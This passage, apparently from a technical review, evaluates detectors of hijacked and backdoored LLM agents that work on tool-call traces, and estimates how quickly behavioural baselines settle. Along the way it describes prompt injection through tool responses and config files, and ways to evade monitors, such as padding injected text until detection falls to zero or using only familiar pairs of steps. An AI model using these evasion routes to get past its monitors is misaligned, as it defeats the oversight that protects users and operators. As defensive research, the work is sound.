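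Zavrak blamed this kind of memorisation for the inflated scores on the random split, because different tasks in RAS-Eval use different subsets of the tools. The number computed from the arguments may also let a detector rely on memorisation. If honest sessions of a task usually open the same file, they share a number, and a detector that has seen it in training can treat any other number as suspicious. The detector has no such number to compare with when the task is new.

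The drop is direct evidence that behaviour varies between tasks, since both tests used the same kinds of attack. The low score on new tasks is also partly due to the attacks. They mostly changed the text of arguments and responses rather than which tools the agents called, so they were hard to detect from metadata. Attacks that made agents call unusual tools might have been easier to detect.

### False alerts from the best detectors

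The best detectors in the study were tree ensembles, which combine the results of many decision trees. On unseen tasks, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.975 and random forest reached 0.974. Both used the average and the maximum of a session's embeddings, which discard the order of the calls. GraphSAGE, a neural network that also received the links between calls, did worse, so the order of the tools added little to the information in the text.

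Applied to 10,000 legitimate sessions, the reported false-positive rates would produce these alerts:

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% | 710 |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% | 1,910 |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% | 1,280 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% | 1,070 |

Reading XGBoost's 710 false alerts at five minutes each would take 59 hours. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, as in the company example from the opening section, about one alert in 770 would be real. XGBoost and random forest have almost the same AUROC, but random forest raises nearly three times as many false alerts. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks sessions, and the number of alerts also depends on the threshold.

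The false-positive rates are rough. A typical split has about 120 benign sessions, a fifth of the total, so XGBoost's 7.1% represents only eight or nine of them.

Small changes to arguments were the hardest attacks to find. In one of the test splits, GraphSAGE caught 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those that altered arguments alone. Zavrak explained that replacing a single value, such as a file path, may change the embedding no more than ordinary variation does. The invoice attack from the opening section is of this type because it changes only an email address.

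The detectors also did much worse on a second benchmark, ATBench, which has 999 usable sessions, 2,084 tools and no shared tasks. The best AUROC was 0.784, from a random forest that flagged 21% of benign sessions. Zavrak attributed the difficulty to short sessions and subtle attacks. The lack of repeated tasks probably contributed too, since even a random split leaves the detectors few tasks to memorise.

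### Which model produced the session

Zavrak's benign sessions came from eight models, but every attack in RAS-Eval targeted one of them, glm-4-flash. A detector could score well by recognising that model's style. Zavrak checked whether metadata could identify benign glm-4-flash sessions and got an AUROC of 0.41, which is no better than guessing. The check did not cover the text, which is more likely to show a model's style and gave the best detectors nearly all of their information. The benchmark had too few benign glm-4-flash sessions for a test on that model alone.

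Other work suggests the leak could matter. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 traces from six models on 100 kinds of task. Half came from agents with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour such as copying files whenever a request contains the word "confidential". A random forest used 51 features of each trace, including the time each step took, the order of tools and the size of the outputs. It was 92.7% accurate when the training and test traces came from the same model. On traces from other models it was 49.2% accurate, about the same as guessing.

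Training on all six models raised accuracy to 89.8%. When Sanna also told the detector which model had produced each trace, accuracy rose to 90.6%, so most of the recovery came from the broader training data. Sanna calculated that at that accuracy, 10,000 sessions a day, 100 of them backdoored, would produce about 703 false alerts, close to XGBoost's total above.

Timing features were among those that varied most between models, and Sanna acknowledged that they may partly reflect each provider's servers. The backdoors were also fairly conspicuous. Sanna confirmed that every backdoored trace differed from the benign average by more than one standard deviation on at least two features.

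A detector trained on traces from several models can still work on a new one. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find process errors in agents' traces, such as ignoring an error message or acting on weak evidence. They had traces from six models, and the detector kept its advantage over an untrained version when they excluded one model from the training data. Unlike Sanna's detectors, it had trained on several models before it was tested on the new one. However, its tasks all came from the same benchmark, and the errors were not attacks.

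### Where the 66.7% false-positive rate came from

Zavrak also mentions an earlier detector with a false-positive rate of 66.7%, far higher than any in the table above. It comes from Del Rosario's *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026). Zavrak's comparison of earlier systems lists it as XGBoost or random forest, but Del Rosario retrained a language model with 8 billion parameters to classify each trace as benign, suspicious or malicious. The traces were in the format of OpenTelemetry, a standard for logging what software does.

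The test had only 30 traces, half of them benign. The model labelled 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious, which gives the 66.7% false-positive rate, and the other five suspicious. It classified no traces as benign. If "suspicious" also counts as an alert, the false-positive rate was 100%. With so few traces, the 66.7% figure is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 88%. The model also labelled only nine of the 15 attacks malicious, a smaller share than for the benign traces.

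In one of the false alarms, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. The model classified this as data theft. It also misclassified a routine software release as an attempt to gain extra privileges.

Del Rosario blamed the training data. The 80,851 examples included few benign workflows, and about 90% of the examples focused on attacks, by Del Rosario's estimate. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the paper's list of sources, in which general examples of helpful and factually accurate answers make up nearly a quarter of the total. The shortage of benign workflows is still a plausible cause, because a model whose multi-step training examples are mainly attacks may treat any series of steps as an attack.

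Del Rosario then told the model that most company workflows are benign and gave it one benign and one malicious worked example, but the results did not change. Retraining on equal numbers of benign and malicious traces would test the explanation properly, but Del Rosario only proposed it. The 66.7% therefore shows what can happen when a detector has seen too little normal behaviour of any kind, and doesn't measure the effect of unseen tasks.

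### New tasks with familiar tools

On a different benchmark, however, a detector did no worse on unseen tasks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial traces covering email, banking, web, coding and medical work. They trained a simple classifier on how often each tool appeared in a trace. Its AUROC was 0.777 on the standard split and 0.788 on 35 unseen tasks.

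The difference probably lies in how the benchmarks assign tools. In AgentDrift, all tasks in a domain share one set of tools, so tool names reveal less about which task the agent is doing, and a new task brings no new names. In RAS-Eval, different tasks use different subsets of tools. How well a detector handles an unseen task therefore depends on whether the task changes the features the detector uses. An office agent that answers a new kind of question using the same mailbox and files might cause little trouble, while one that needs a newly installed tool could cause a great deal.

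Abbasi and colleagues tested this by replacing a growing share of the tool names with "unknown" during the test, leaving the traces otherwise unchanged. Their detectors were a GRU, which is a neural network that reads the tools in order, and two logistic regressions. One regression used tool counts and general features such as trace length, and the other used only the general features.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
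|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, tools in order | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Tool counts and general features | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| General features only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |

The detectors' accuracy ranking reversed completely between familiar and unfamiliar tools. The detector that was most accurate on familiar tools became the least accurate, and its false alerts rose from about 450 to 7,370 per 10,000 legitimate sessions. The detector that used tool counts lost its advantage over the one that ignored tool names once roughly half of the tool calls were to unknown tools.

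The GRU failed because no training trace had contained an unknown tool. It had an input for unknown tools, but that input was untrained and happened to push sessions towards being classified as attacks. Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed this by randomly replacing 20% of the tool names with "unknown" during training. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid, although the AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794.

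Much of the general features' value came from the length of tool responses, which attackers can change because they write part of the text the agent reads. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text in each attack, the share of attacks the GRU caught fell from 68% to zero. They did not check whether the longer text would still fool an agent. Response length is also one of the three items in Zavrak's metadata.

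### Moving to a different benchmark

In practice, a company that buys a trained detector uses it on new tasks, tools and agents all at once. Abbasi and colleagues approximated this by training five detectors on AgentDrift and testing them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, another security benchmark. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.473 to 0.520, about what guessing would score. Detectors of the same kinds scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when they were trained on AgentDojo itself and tested on other tasks there.

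The 0.996 came from a word-counting detector that had mostly learned to recognise AgentDojo's attack text. Five fixed phrases occurred in 99.6% of the traces with a successful attack and in none of the benign ones. Holding out tasks did not prevent this, because the attacks used the same phrases in every task. Zavrak's task-disjoint split would not rule out a similar shortcut in RAS-Eval, where the attacks came from a single released set.

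One detector, AlignmentCheck, worked on both benchmarks. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. It was not trained on either benchmark and reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, although its developers may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. The version that used an open model still flagged 17% of benign traces.

Few researchers run tests this demanding. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that six included no test on a second benchmark or data source. The main results in *TrajAD* (2026) come from the same 13 tasks as its training data. The evaluation of TraceAegis, another detector in the review, included no test of changed conditions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test traces in these evaluations, far more than a company would expect to see.

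### Baselines built only from normal behaviour

Most of the detectors so far were supervised classifiers trained on labelled attacks as well as benign sessions, so they had more information than a baseline gets. Even the version of Zavrak's detector that was first trained on benign sessions alone was then trained on labelled attacks. With metadata, its AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.510.

The available results for pure baselines are poor. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reported that standard methods without labels reached an F1 score of at most 0.69 on agents' plans. F1 combines the share of anomalies that a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and anomalous plans, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67.

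*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a test closer to what a security team would do. It combined recorded AgentDojo tasks into long sessions for 12 simulated users, each with a different mix of email, calendar and file work. One baseline used 24 earlier sessions from the same user, and another used the earlier part of the current session. Both recorded how often the agent used each tool, how much the arguments varied and how much time passed between calls. During one or two tasks in each attacked session, a hijacked agent made calls the user had not asked for.

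At a 5% false-positive rate, the behavioural detectors caught between 7% and 12% of the hijacks, while a random alarm would have caught 5%. Checking each call against what the user had asked for caught 76% at the same false-positive rate.

The tasks in these sessions were familiar kinds of work, and each user's mix of tasks stayed the same on average, so the sessions were a fairly easy test for the baselines. But a session contained 20 to 30 tasks and about 51 tool calls, and a hijack might add only a call or two. The totals could easily change by more than that from one honest session to the next, depending on which tasks the user requested.

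## Agents in fixed workflows: where a baseline can work

Some agents have few decisions to make. A hospital might use one only to direct patients to the right department, so every normal run would follow much the same steps. Sendmail's baseline settled because its code fixed where most calls occurred, and a strict workflow can constrain an agent similarly. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector for such agents and got much better results than the pure baselines in the previous section.

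TraceAegis reads the log of a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The log records the input and output of each tool call and the order of the calls. TraceAegis doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning, which companies often keep confidential.

### Levels and units

One of the test agents works in a clinic. A patient describes symptoms, and the agent calls tool A1 to get a list of valid symptom keywords. It passes the matching keywords to tool A2, which recommends departments. Each of the 18 departments has its own tool, which returns a checklist for the visit. For example, tool B is for orthopaedics, C is for ear, nose and throat (ENT), and M is for psychiatry.

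TraceAegis builds its profile from normal traces in four steps:

1. It gives each tool a level, starting with the earliest position the tool has held in any trace. It then lowers levels until they never fall along a trace and never rise by more than one at a time. A1 ends up on level 1, A2 on level 2 and the departments on level 3.
2. It treats tools on the same level as interchangeable, so the agent may visit departments in any order.
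3. It cuts each trace into units with one tool from each level. The trace A1, A2, B, M becomes two units: A1, A2, B and A1, A2, M.
4. A language model writes down the conditions under which each unit occurred. If one patient went to orthopaedics with knee pain and another with arm pain, the rule for that unit lists both.

The third step keeps the profile small. There are only 18 departments, but there are 306 ways to visit two of them in order and 4,896 ways to visit three. If all departments were equally common, it would take about 63 visits on average to see every department, but about 1,900 two-department traces to see every ordered pair.

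### Checking three traces

Suppose a patient reports ankle pain and psychological distress. The agent calls A1, A2, B and M. Both units are in the profile, and the symptoms fit the conditions for orthopaedics and psychiatry, so the trace passes. It would also pass if the agent called M before B.

In a second trace, the agent calls B before A1. No normal trace starts with a department, so TraceAegis flags this one for its structure alone.

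In a third trace, a patient has foot pain and the agent calls A1, A2 and C. The order is familiar, so TraceAegis then checks the meaning. A language model finds no match between foot pain and the conditions recorded for ENT visits, so TraceAegis flags the trace.

The comparison of meanings is deliberately lenient. The model is instructed to treat two sets of conditions as matching if they share one similar item, and to tolerate extra or missing items. This prevents false alarms when patients word their symptoms differently. But in an office agent, the same leniency could let through an invoice sent to both the right customer and a stranger.

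### Results in the clinic and in procurement

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They collected 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces for each. Half of the abnormal traces followed unfamiliar routes, for example because a tool's response contained a malicious instruction. The other half followed familiar routes but broke the logic, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

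Their main measure was F1, the score mentioned in the previous section. Its two ingredients are precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With the language model DeepSeek-V3, precision in the clinic was 0.967 and recall 0.963, which gives an F1 of 0.965. In procurement the F1 was 0.932. (The paper's introduction gives the two scores the other way round.)

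Liu and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, but it follows from their other figures. In the clinic, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 anomalies. A precision of 0.967 means that it raised about 299 alerts, so about 10 were false. The reported accuracy of 0.965 fits a test with 300 benign traces, because (289 + 290) / 600 = 0.965. The false-positive rate was therefore about 3.3%. The same calculation gives these results for the other models:

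| Language model | Clinic: F1 | Clinic: false alarms in 300 | Procurement: F1 | Procurement: false alarms in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.965 | 10 | 0.932 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.948 | 23 | 0.936 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.942 | about 25 | 0.906 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.897 | 47 | 0.922 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.814 | 108 | 0.739 | 65 |

If the test used 300 of the 1,300 benign traces, at most 1,000 were left for building the profile. The paper doesn't give the actual number or show how the profile grew, so readers can't tell how many traces the profile needed or whether it had stopped growing.

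At a false alert rate of 3.3%, a clinic with 200 patients a day would get about seven false alerts a day, which someone could check. The company in the opening section, with 100,000 sessions and 10 attacks a day, would get about 3,300 false alerts a day. The F1 score would fall from 0.965 to about 0.006 there, because attacks would be much rarer than in this test, where half of the traces were anomalies.

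Without TraceAegis, DeepSeek-V3 caught 233 of the clinic anomalies and raised 15 false alarms, so the profile improved both figures. In procurement, the profile increased the number of anomalies caught from 227 to 280, but false alarms also rose from 12 to 21.

The structural check worked well with every model Liu and colleagues used. In procurement, it caught all 150 unfamiliar routes with each model. Of the 150 procurement traces with faulty logic, TraceAegis caught 130 with DeepSeek-V3 but only 64 with Gemma.

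The anomalies may also have been easier to spot than real ones. Benign clinic traces averaged 4.7 calls, while traces with unfamiliar routes averaged 3.4 and those with faulty logic 6.6, so the number of calls alone would have given a detector some evidence of an anomaly.

### Removing parts of the detector

Liu and colleagues then removed each main component in turn. With DeepSeek-V3 in the clinic, the results were:

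| Version | F1 | False alarms in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.965 | 10 |
| Without rules about meaning | 0.908 | 31 |
| Without levels and units | 0.756 | 146 |

Without levels, the language model had to write rules for whole traces. One such rule mixed up visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology, and left oncology out of one of its conditions. Splitting traces into units therefore helped in checking meaning as well as order.

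### A trial against a company's red team

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The agent works in five stages: it collects context, prepares it, analyses the code, runs the code to check its findings, and writes a report. The company's red team, employees who attack its systems to test them, hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read. In one attack, the instructions made the agent write its report before checking its findings. In another, they replaced a link to legitimate code with a script that opened an outside connection.

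TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such disturbances, or 94.3%. It also found 14 plainly abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool responses. The 94.3% is a detection rate, although the paper calls it accuracy, and no count of false alarms accompanies it. The attacks took place in an isolated test environment, so the trial doesn't show how many alerts the company's staff would have faced in ordinary work.

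### A profile that can only become looser

Liu and colleagues describe their profile as monotonic. If R(X) is the set of relations between tools that TraceAegis learns from a collection of traces X, then

R(X ∪ Y) ⊇ R(X) ∪ R(Y).

New normal traces can add relations but never remove any, which is harmless in a closed workflow. Once the clinic profile contains all 18 departments, traces from further patients add nothing new. Sendmail's table of pairs also never shrank, but it eventually stopped growing.

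Problems arise when a legitimate request doesn't follow the workflow. Suppose a patient already has an orthopaedics appointment and asks only for the checklist. The agent calls only B. B has now come first in a normal trace, so it moves to level 1. Levels can't decrease along a trace, so because of the older trace A1, A2, B, A1 and A2 must move to level 1 as well. If another patient once visited psychiatry and then orthopaedics, M also drops to level 1.

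TraceAegis now treats all four tools as interchangeable and cuts their traces into units of one tool each. The trace that called B before A1 passes the structural check, because B, A1 and A2 are all familiar units. The check of meaning also suffers, because psychiatry is now in a separate unit from the calls that contained the symptoms. When the agent sends a patient with back pain there, TraceAegis can't compare the department with the symptoms.

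The level-setting procedure can't undo this, because it only lowers levels. The formal property doesn't quite hold either, since the relation that put A1 above A2 has disappeared. A single unusual trace here can loosen the rules for tools that don't appear in it, whereas a new pair in sendmail's table permitted only that pair at that distance.

An office agent would trigger the same collapse almost immediately. If it searches the mailbox, reads a file and searches again, the second search moves the file tool up to level 1. Agents with varied tasks return to earlier tools all the time, so the tool levels would soon flatten. The detector would then accept nearly any order of known tools, which is the permissive failure described earlier.

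The rules about meaning are less strictly monotonic. When the language model merges conditions, it is instructed to keep those found in most traces and drop outliers. This stops a single odd trace from widening a rule, but it can also remove rare legitimate cases. If very few patients with heart trouble report jaw pain, the cardiology rule may omit that symptom, and the next heart patient who reports it will set off a false alarm.

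The difficulty extends beyond TraceAegis. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1967 proof by Gold that examples of permitted behaviour alone can't, in general, identify the rules behind it. A learning program has to generalise beyond its examples, but without examples of forbidden behaviour it has no way to detect when it has generalised too far. One standard method tested in the paper merged everything into a single state that accepted every trace. Specialists in process mining, which reconstructs workflows from logs, call a model that allows steps in any order a "flower model".

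Cho and colleagues limited generalisation by allowing one activity to follow another only if it did so in the recorded traces. They also dropped most transitions that occurred only once. On twelve public datasets, this produced compact maps of 7 to 43 states. On the eight real datasets with known outcomes, the maps rejected at least 99.9% of traces whose steps had been shuffled. For a coding agent, the main pattern of searching, editing and running code appeared within 80 traces, but rare commands were still appearing at 1,200.

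A trace's fit to the compact map alone was no better than guessing at predicting whether the agent would fail, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Cho and colleagues reached an AUROC of up to 0.94 by adding details such as how often the agent visited each state, and by training on runs labelled as successes or failures. They also acknowledge that an attacker could get past the map by using only familiar pairs of steps.

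### Learning from damaged traces

One way around the lack of forbidden examples is to make some. The team behind *TrajAD* took 34,436 successful traces from 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and embodied AI, where an agent acts in a physical or simulated space. For each trace they chose a step, usually near the middle, damaged it, and had a language model write the rest of the run. The damage was of three kinds:

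- Failure: the agent reasons wrongly, picks the wrong tool or passes it invalid arguments.
- Inefficiency: the agent finishes the task but goes round in a loop or takes a detour.
- Unwarranted continuation: the agent carries on after the task is finished, or when it is impossible.

This produced 31,742 usable damaged traces. Together with their originals, they form TrajBench, a dataset of 63,484 traces. The program recorded which step it damaged, so nobody had to label the traces by hand. When people checked 500 examples, they agreed with the label for the type of damage in 96.2% of cases and with the label for its location in 94.5%.

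The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to say whether a trace was normal and to find the first bad step. They measured detection by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for anomalous and normal traces. A model counted as finding the error only if it named the right step and reproduced enough of its content, because models in early experiments could often guess the step number.

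| Model | Macro-F1 | Errors located |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, no special training | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-mini, no special training | 30.7% | 3.3% |

The general-purpose models tended to treat the agent's actions as valid. In one example, an agent repeated a cleaning action, and the untrained model missed the repetition because the agent still reached its goal. All four general-purpose models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the test is weak evidence of how the much larger models of 2026 would perform. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the same data raised its score from 67.9% to 79.0%, still below the smaller trained model's 81.8%.

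TrajAD also detected errors in a kind of task missing from its training data. When trained without embodied AI tasks, it still reached a macro-F1 of 83.1% on them, compared with 83.8% when trained with them. However, it located only 38.3% of the errors, down from 52.5%.

This result looks better than the drop on unseen tasks in the previous section, but the same method produced the damaged traces in every domain. A language model wrote the end of each damaged trace, while the normal traces came from an existing collection, so the detector may have learned to recognise the model's writing as well as the mistakes.

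### Whether artificial damage resembles misuse

None of the damage in TrajBench represents an attack. A detector trained on failure and waste might not flag an agent that sends an invoice to the right customer but copies in a stranger, because the agent has completed its task without a loop, a detour or an unnecessary step. Some of the TraceAegis anomalies are closer to attacks, since they involve searches for sensitive files or malicious instructions in a tool's response. Another, sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry, looks more like a fault than something an attacker would want.

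Other researchers have tried to make artificial errors more realistic. *CORRECT* (2025) pairs each successful trace with the most similar human-labelled real failure and models new errors on that failure. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) ties each of its 22 types of fault, such as a default setting that lets an agent wait forever for a reply, to a verified bug report or a peer-reviewed study. Both approaches make simulated accidents more realistic, but an attacker chooses a method to suit the target, and that method need not resemble past bugs.

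*ADR* (2026) describes a detection system in use at a company, where analysts judged 34% of the alerts they reviewed to be genuine and 49% to be false. The other 17% were real detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers. The most common genuine incidents involved exposed credentials such as passwords, while many kinds of attack in the system's benchmark hardly ever occurred. False alarms came largely from long, complicated sessions, such as analysing a large codebase. An agent can expose a password while following its normal procedure, so a detector trained on loops and wrong turns might miss the most common kind of incident.

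### The conditions behind the good results

The profile can stay small because the workflow leaves few choices at each step, not only because an agent has few tools. The clinic agent had only 20 tools apart from those for handling files, but the procurement agent had 55. The procurement agent looks up which of two divisions handles an item, whether the budget is small or large, and which of 12 ways of buying applies, then submits the request. That makes 2 × 2 × 12 = 48 routes of four calls each, out of about 9.2 million possible four-call sequences with 55 tools.

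The procedures were also stable. In both scenarios the result of one call largely determined the next, and the agent that looked for security flaws always worked through its stages in the same order. The profile would need new traces if the company added a new way of buying or the clinic let patients go straight to a department, and the clinic's change would also remove much of the profile's structure.

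Finally, the test tasks resembled the training tasks. Zavrak notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so a clinic profile is no use in procurement. Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, measured what happens when the tasks change but the agents and their tools stay the same. Their detector is trained on both legitimate and hijacked runs of seven agents, and uses the order of actions and the source of each argument. A language model decides the unclear cases. The main version blocked 3.6% of legitimate runs when the tasks resembled its training tasks, and 35.6% on a separate set of handwritten tasks. Many of the handwritten requests told the agent to take details such as an account number from a file. The detector treated this as a sign of an attack because most of its training requests included such details. Other handwritten requests led to sequences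 of tools that were not in its training data.

A simpler, rule-based version of the detector blocked fewer legitimate runs when its training traces were closer to the test traces. On the handwritten tasks, it blocked 20.9% of legitimate runs when none of its training traces came from that set, 12.9% when it had learned from other traces in the set, and 4.9% when Sequeira and colleagues tested it on the same traces it had learned from. The paper's abstract reports the last result, as 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed.

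## Calculating whether an agent's behaviour will settle

A security team can use a few thousand recorded sessions to estimate how many false alerts a baseline would raise, how long it would take to settle, and whether a separate baseline for each task would work better. The calculation takes four steps. The office agent in the example below and all its figures are invented.

A company tries the agent out with a small group of staff, who start 50 sessions a day for 40 working days, producing 2,000 traces. The company plans to offer the agent to everyone and expects 1,000 sessions a day. The detector keeps a list of every pattern in the traces and flags any session whose pattern isn't on the list.

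The length of the trial matters as well as the number of sessions. Somayaji (2000) found that pH tended to accept baselines too early for programs that made many system calls in a short time. A baseline built from two thousand sessions over two busy days would have the same weakness, since those sessions might include no month-end work.

### Step 1: How often the next session will be new

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next session will show a pattern missing from the list:

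chance of a new pattern ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of sessions and f₁ is the number of patterns that occurred exactly once.

This works because a session removed at random from the 2,000 can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its pattern will be missing from the other 1,999 only if that pattern occurred once. If 700 sessions have a pattern that occurred once, the chance of removing one of them is 700/2,000, or 35%.

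A pattern with probability p is absent from n sessions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the average chance that the next session shows a new pattern is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ. The expected value of f₁/n is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the same sum for n − 1 sessions, so the two are nearly equal.

The team makes this calculation for three descriptions of the same 2,000 sessions:

| Description | Patterns that occurred once | Chance that the next session is new | Alerts a day |
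|---|---|---|---|
| Set of tools | 40 | 2% | 20 |
| Tools in order | 700 | 35% | 350 |
| Tools in order, with arguments | 1,990 | 99.5% | 995 |

At five minutes an alert, 20 alerts take an hour and 40 minutes a day, and 350 take 29 hours.

If the description breaks each session into several patterns, such as pairs of tools used one after the other, the team should count the sessions that contain at least one pattern found in no other session. Each pattern gives a session another chance to contain something new.

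With 2,000 sessions, the 35% is fairly precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of the estimate at about 0.61/n, so the typical error here is no more than 1.8 percentage points. The error on the 2% is smaller, at about 0.3 points, because a count of 40 usually varies by about its square root, or about six, from one sample to another.

The estimate is less reliable when the sample is small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers one question 15 times. Three of the answers' six meanings occur only once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. The true value in the example is 21%, but a fourth meaning that occurred only once would have raised the estimate to 27%.

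Very low rates are also hard to establish. The company in the opening section could tolerate only about one unfamiliar honest session in 11,000. If the team found no single-occurrence patterns in 2,000 sessions, it would estimate the rate as zero, but a true rate of 0.15%, or 1 in 670, would produce that result about 5% of the time. The team would need about 110,000 sessions to expect even ten single-occurrence patterns at a rate of 1 in 11,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that the estimate can remain wrong by a large factor, even in big samples, unless the patterns' probabilities meet certain conditions.

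### What the coarser description misses

The jump from 2% to 35% comes from recording the order of tool use. In the clinic that Liu and colleagues studied, the agent could visit orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, which makes two sequences but only one set of tools. An agent that makes five independent look-ups can make them in 120 different orders.

*Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to logs of business processes, at the level of single activities, pairs of successive activities or whole traces. One of its examples has nine events: A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E. Two activities, D and E, occur once, so the simple estimate is 2/9, or 22%, while the paper's slightly corrected formula gives 18%. The same events form eight pairs, six of which occur once, so the simple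 estimate for pairs is 75%.

*SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes a free Python library that does these calculations and reports two measures for each description. Completeness is the share of all patterns that the log contains, and coverage is the probability that the next pattern is already in the log. The number of alerts depends on coverage rather than completeness, because a missing pattern that turns up once a year causes only one alert a year.

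The set of tools looks much the best choice until the team checks which attacks it would reveal:

| Attack | New set of tools? | New order? | New arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on automatic forwarding, a tool the agent never used in the trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads 300 files before replying, instead of one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Requests a payment first and checks the supplier afterwards | No | Yes | Yes |
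| Emails an invoice to a stranger | No | No | Yes |

A detector that uses the order of tools would flag the second and third attacks, but each would be one alert among about 350 that day. One that uses the tools' arguments would flag all four attacks, but it would also flag nearly every legitimate session.

The team can look for a description in between. Suppose it keeps the set of tools but also records whether the agent read one file, two to ten, or more than ten. If f₁ rises from 40 to 60, the detector raises 30 alerts a day instead of 20. It also catches the agent that reads 300 files, provided that honest sessions with those tools never read more than ten. Recounting f₁ takes seconds, so the team can try dozens of descriptions before it builds anything.

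### Step 2: How long the list will keep growing

Good–Turing gives only the current rate of new patterns. To forecast that rate, the team plots the number of distinct patterns, V, against the number of sessions, n, and fits the curve

V(n) = K n^b.

The exponent b lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the faster the list keeps growing. Linguists call this Heaps' law and use it to describe how the number of different words grows with the length of a text.

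Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope b. Suppose the trial produced 416 distinct tool sequences in the first 500 sessions and 956 in all 2,000. Then

b = log(956/416) / log(2,000/500) = 0.6,

and K is 10. A real fit would use many points, not just two.

The slope of the curve itself gives the number of new patterns per session:

K b n^(b − 1) = 6 / n^0.4.

For this rate to fall to 0.01, n^0.4 must reach 600, which happens after about 8.8 million sessions. At 1,000 sessions a day, that takes 24 years, and the list then holds about 147,000 sequences. Reaching a rate of 1 in 11,000 would take about three million years.

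A small change in b makes an enormous difference. With K still at 10, the results are:

| b | Sessions until new patterns fall to 0.01 a session | Time at 1,000 sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22,000 | 3 weeks |
| 0.5 | 250,000 | 8 months |
| 0.6 | 8.8 million | 24 years |
| 0.7 | 3 billion | 8,300 years |

The fit should leave out the first few hundred sessions. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) explains that nearly every word is new at the start of a text, so vocabulary grows linearly at first and follows the power law only later. Here the formula can't hold before session 316, because until then it gives more sequences than there have been sessions.

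The far end of the curve is also uncertain. According to *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024), Heaps' law typically holds over a few orders of magnitude, after which growth slows because few unused words remain. An agent with a limited repertoire would similarly show new behaviours more slowly as fewer remained, so the 24-year estimate would be too pessimistic.

Other methods forecast new patterns without assuming a curve, but they don't reach nearly as far. The Good–Toulmin estimate for a further t × n sessions is

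t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …,

where f₂ is the number of patterns that occurred twice, and so on. It works well up to a doubling of the sample. Beyond that it becomes unstable, because with t at 10, a single sequence that occurred six times changes the forecast by a million. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, found better estimators and proved that accurate forecasts can reach at most a multiple of n proportional to log n. The natural logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6, whereas 8.8 million sessions is 4,400 times the trial. The 24 years therefore rests almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

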